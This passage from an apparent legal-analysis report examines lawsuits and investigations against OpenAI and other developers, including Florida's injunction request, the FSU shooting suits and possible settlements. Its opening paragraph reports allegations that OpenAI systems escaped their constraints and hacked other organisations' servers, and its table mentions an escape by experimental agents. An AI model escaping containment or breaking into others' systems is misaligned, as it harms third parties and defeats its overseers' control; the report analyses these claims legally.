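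On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

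The request goes well beyond the original suit. To get a temporary injunction, a plaintiff must show a substantial likelihood of winning the underlying case, and proof that OpenAI misled parents would not establish that its test environments are unsafe. The judge could more easily grant the part about minors. The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### The Florida State University shooting

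Uthmeier is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. The investigation may not lead to charges, and prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had the state of mind the offence requires. In Florida, carelessness counts as manslaughter only if it shows reckless disregard for human life. A documented warning that ChatGPT was helping people plan shootings would be the most important evidence prosecutors could find.

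OpenAI also faces civil suits over the shooting. It has asked for their dismissal, arguing that it is not responsible for a third party's crime and that ChatGPT supplied only facts available from public sources. These suits mainly concern what ChatGPT told the gunman. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's staff had flagged him and asked to call the police, so a ruling for OpenAI would not necessarily help it in the Tumbler Ridge cases. A broad ruling that the First Amendment protects whatever a chatbot writes would help it more, especially against the aiding and abetting claim.

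### Questions the courts may never reach

Each of these cases could answer a question that matters to the hospital families, but each could also end before a court gets to it:

| Case | Open question | What could end it first |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Is a chief executive personally liable for approving a decision to overrule safety staff? | A move to British Columbia, or a ruling that OpenAI owed strangers no duty |
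| California v. OpenAI | Is an escape by experimental AI agents foreseeable, and what containment is reasonable? | An agreed order, or a ruling only on misleading statements |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic and others | Can a court restrain developers because of their own leaders' warnings, before a disaster? | A ruling that the nonprofits cannot sue, or that the issue is for legislators |
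| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Can a chief executive be personally liable for assuring the public that an AI product is safe? | A ruling limited to children's use of ChatGPT |
| Florida State University suits | Does a developer answer for a crime if its model gave the criminal public information? | A ruling on free speech |

Many of the cases may also settle. OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs had been in mediation, but *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused the company in September of walking away. Talks could resume, particularly if the released conversations prove embarrassing. Character.AI and its founders have already agreed to settle. States can also settle, usually by accepting an order under which the company changes its practices but admits no wrongdoing.

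Settlements may keep the strongest cases about ignored warnings from reaching judgment. A company whose files contain a memo like the one in the hospital case has the most to lose from a public trial, so it should be willing to pay the most to settle. The cases that courts do decide may then have weaker evidence, and their outcomes could make executives look safer from liability than they are.

The Tumbler Ridge suits could reveal a good deal even if they never reach a verdict. If Corley lets them go ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand the reviewers' messages and question Altman and Kwon under oath about who decided not to call the police.
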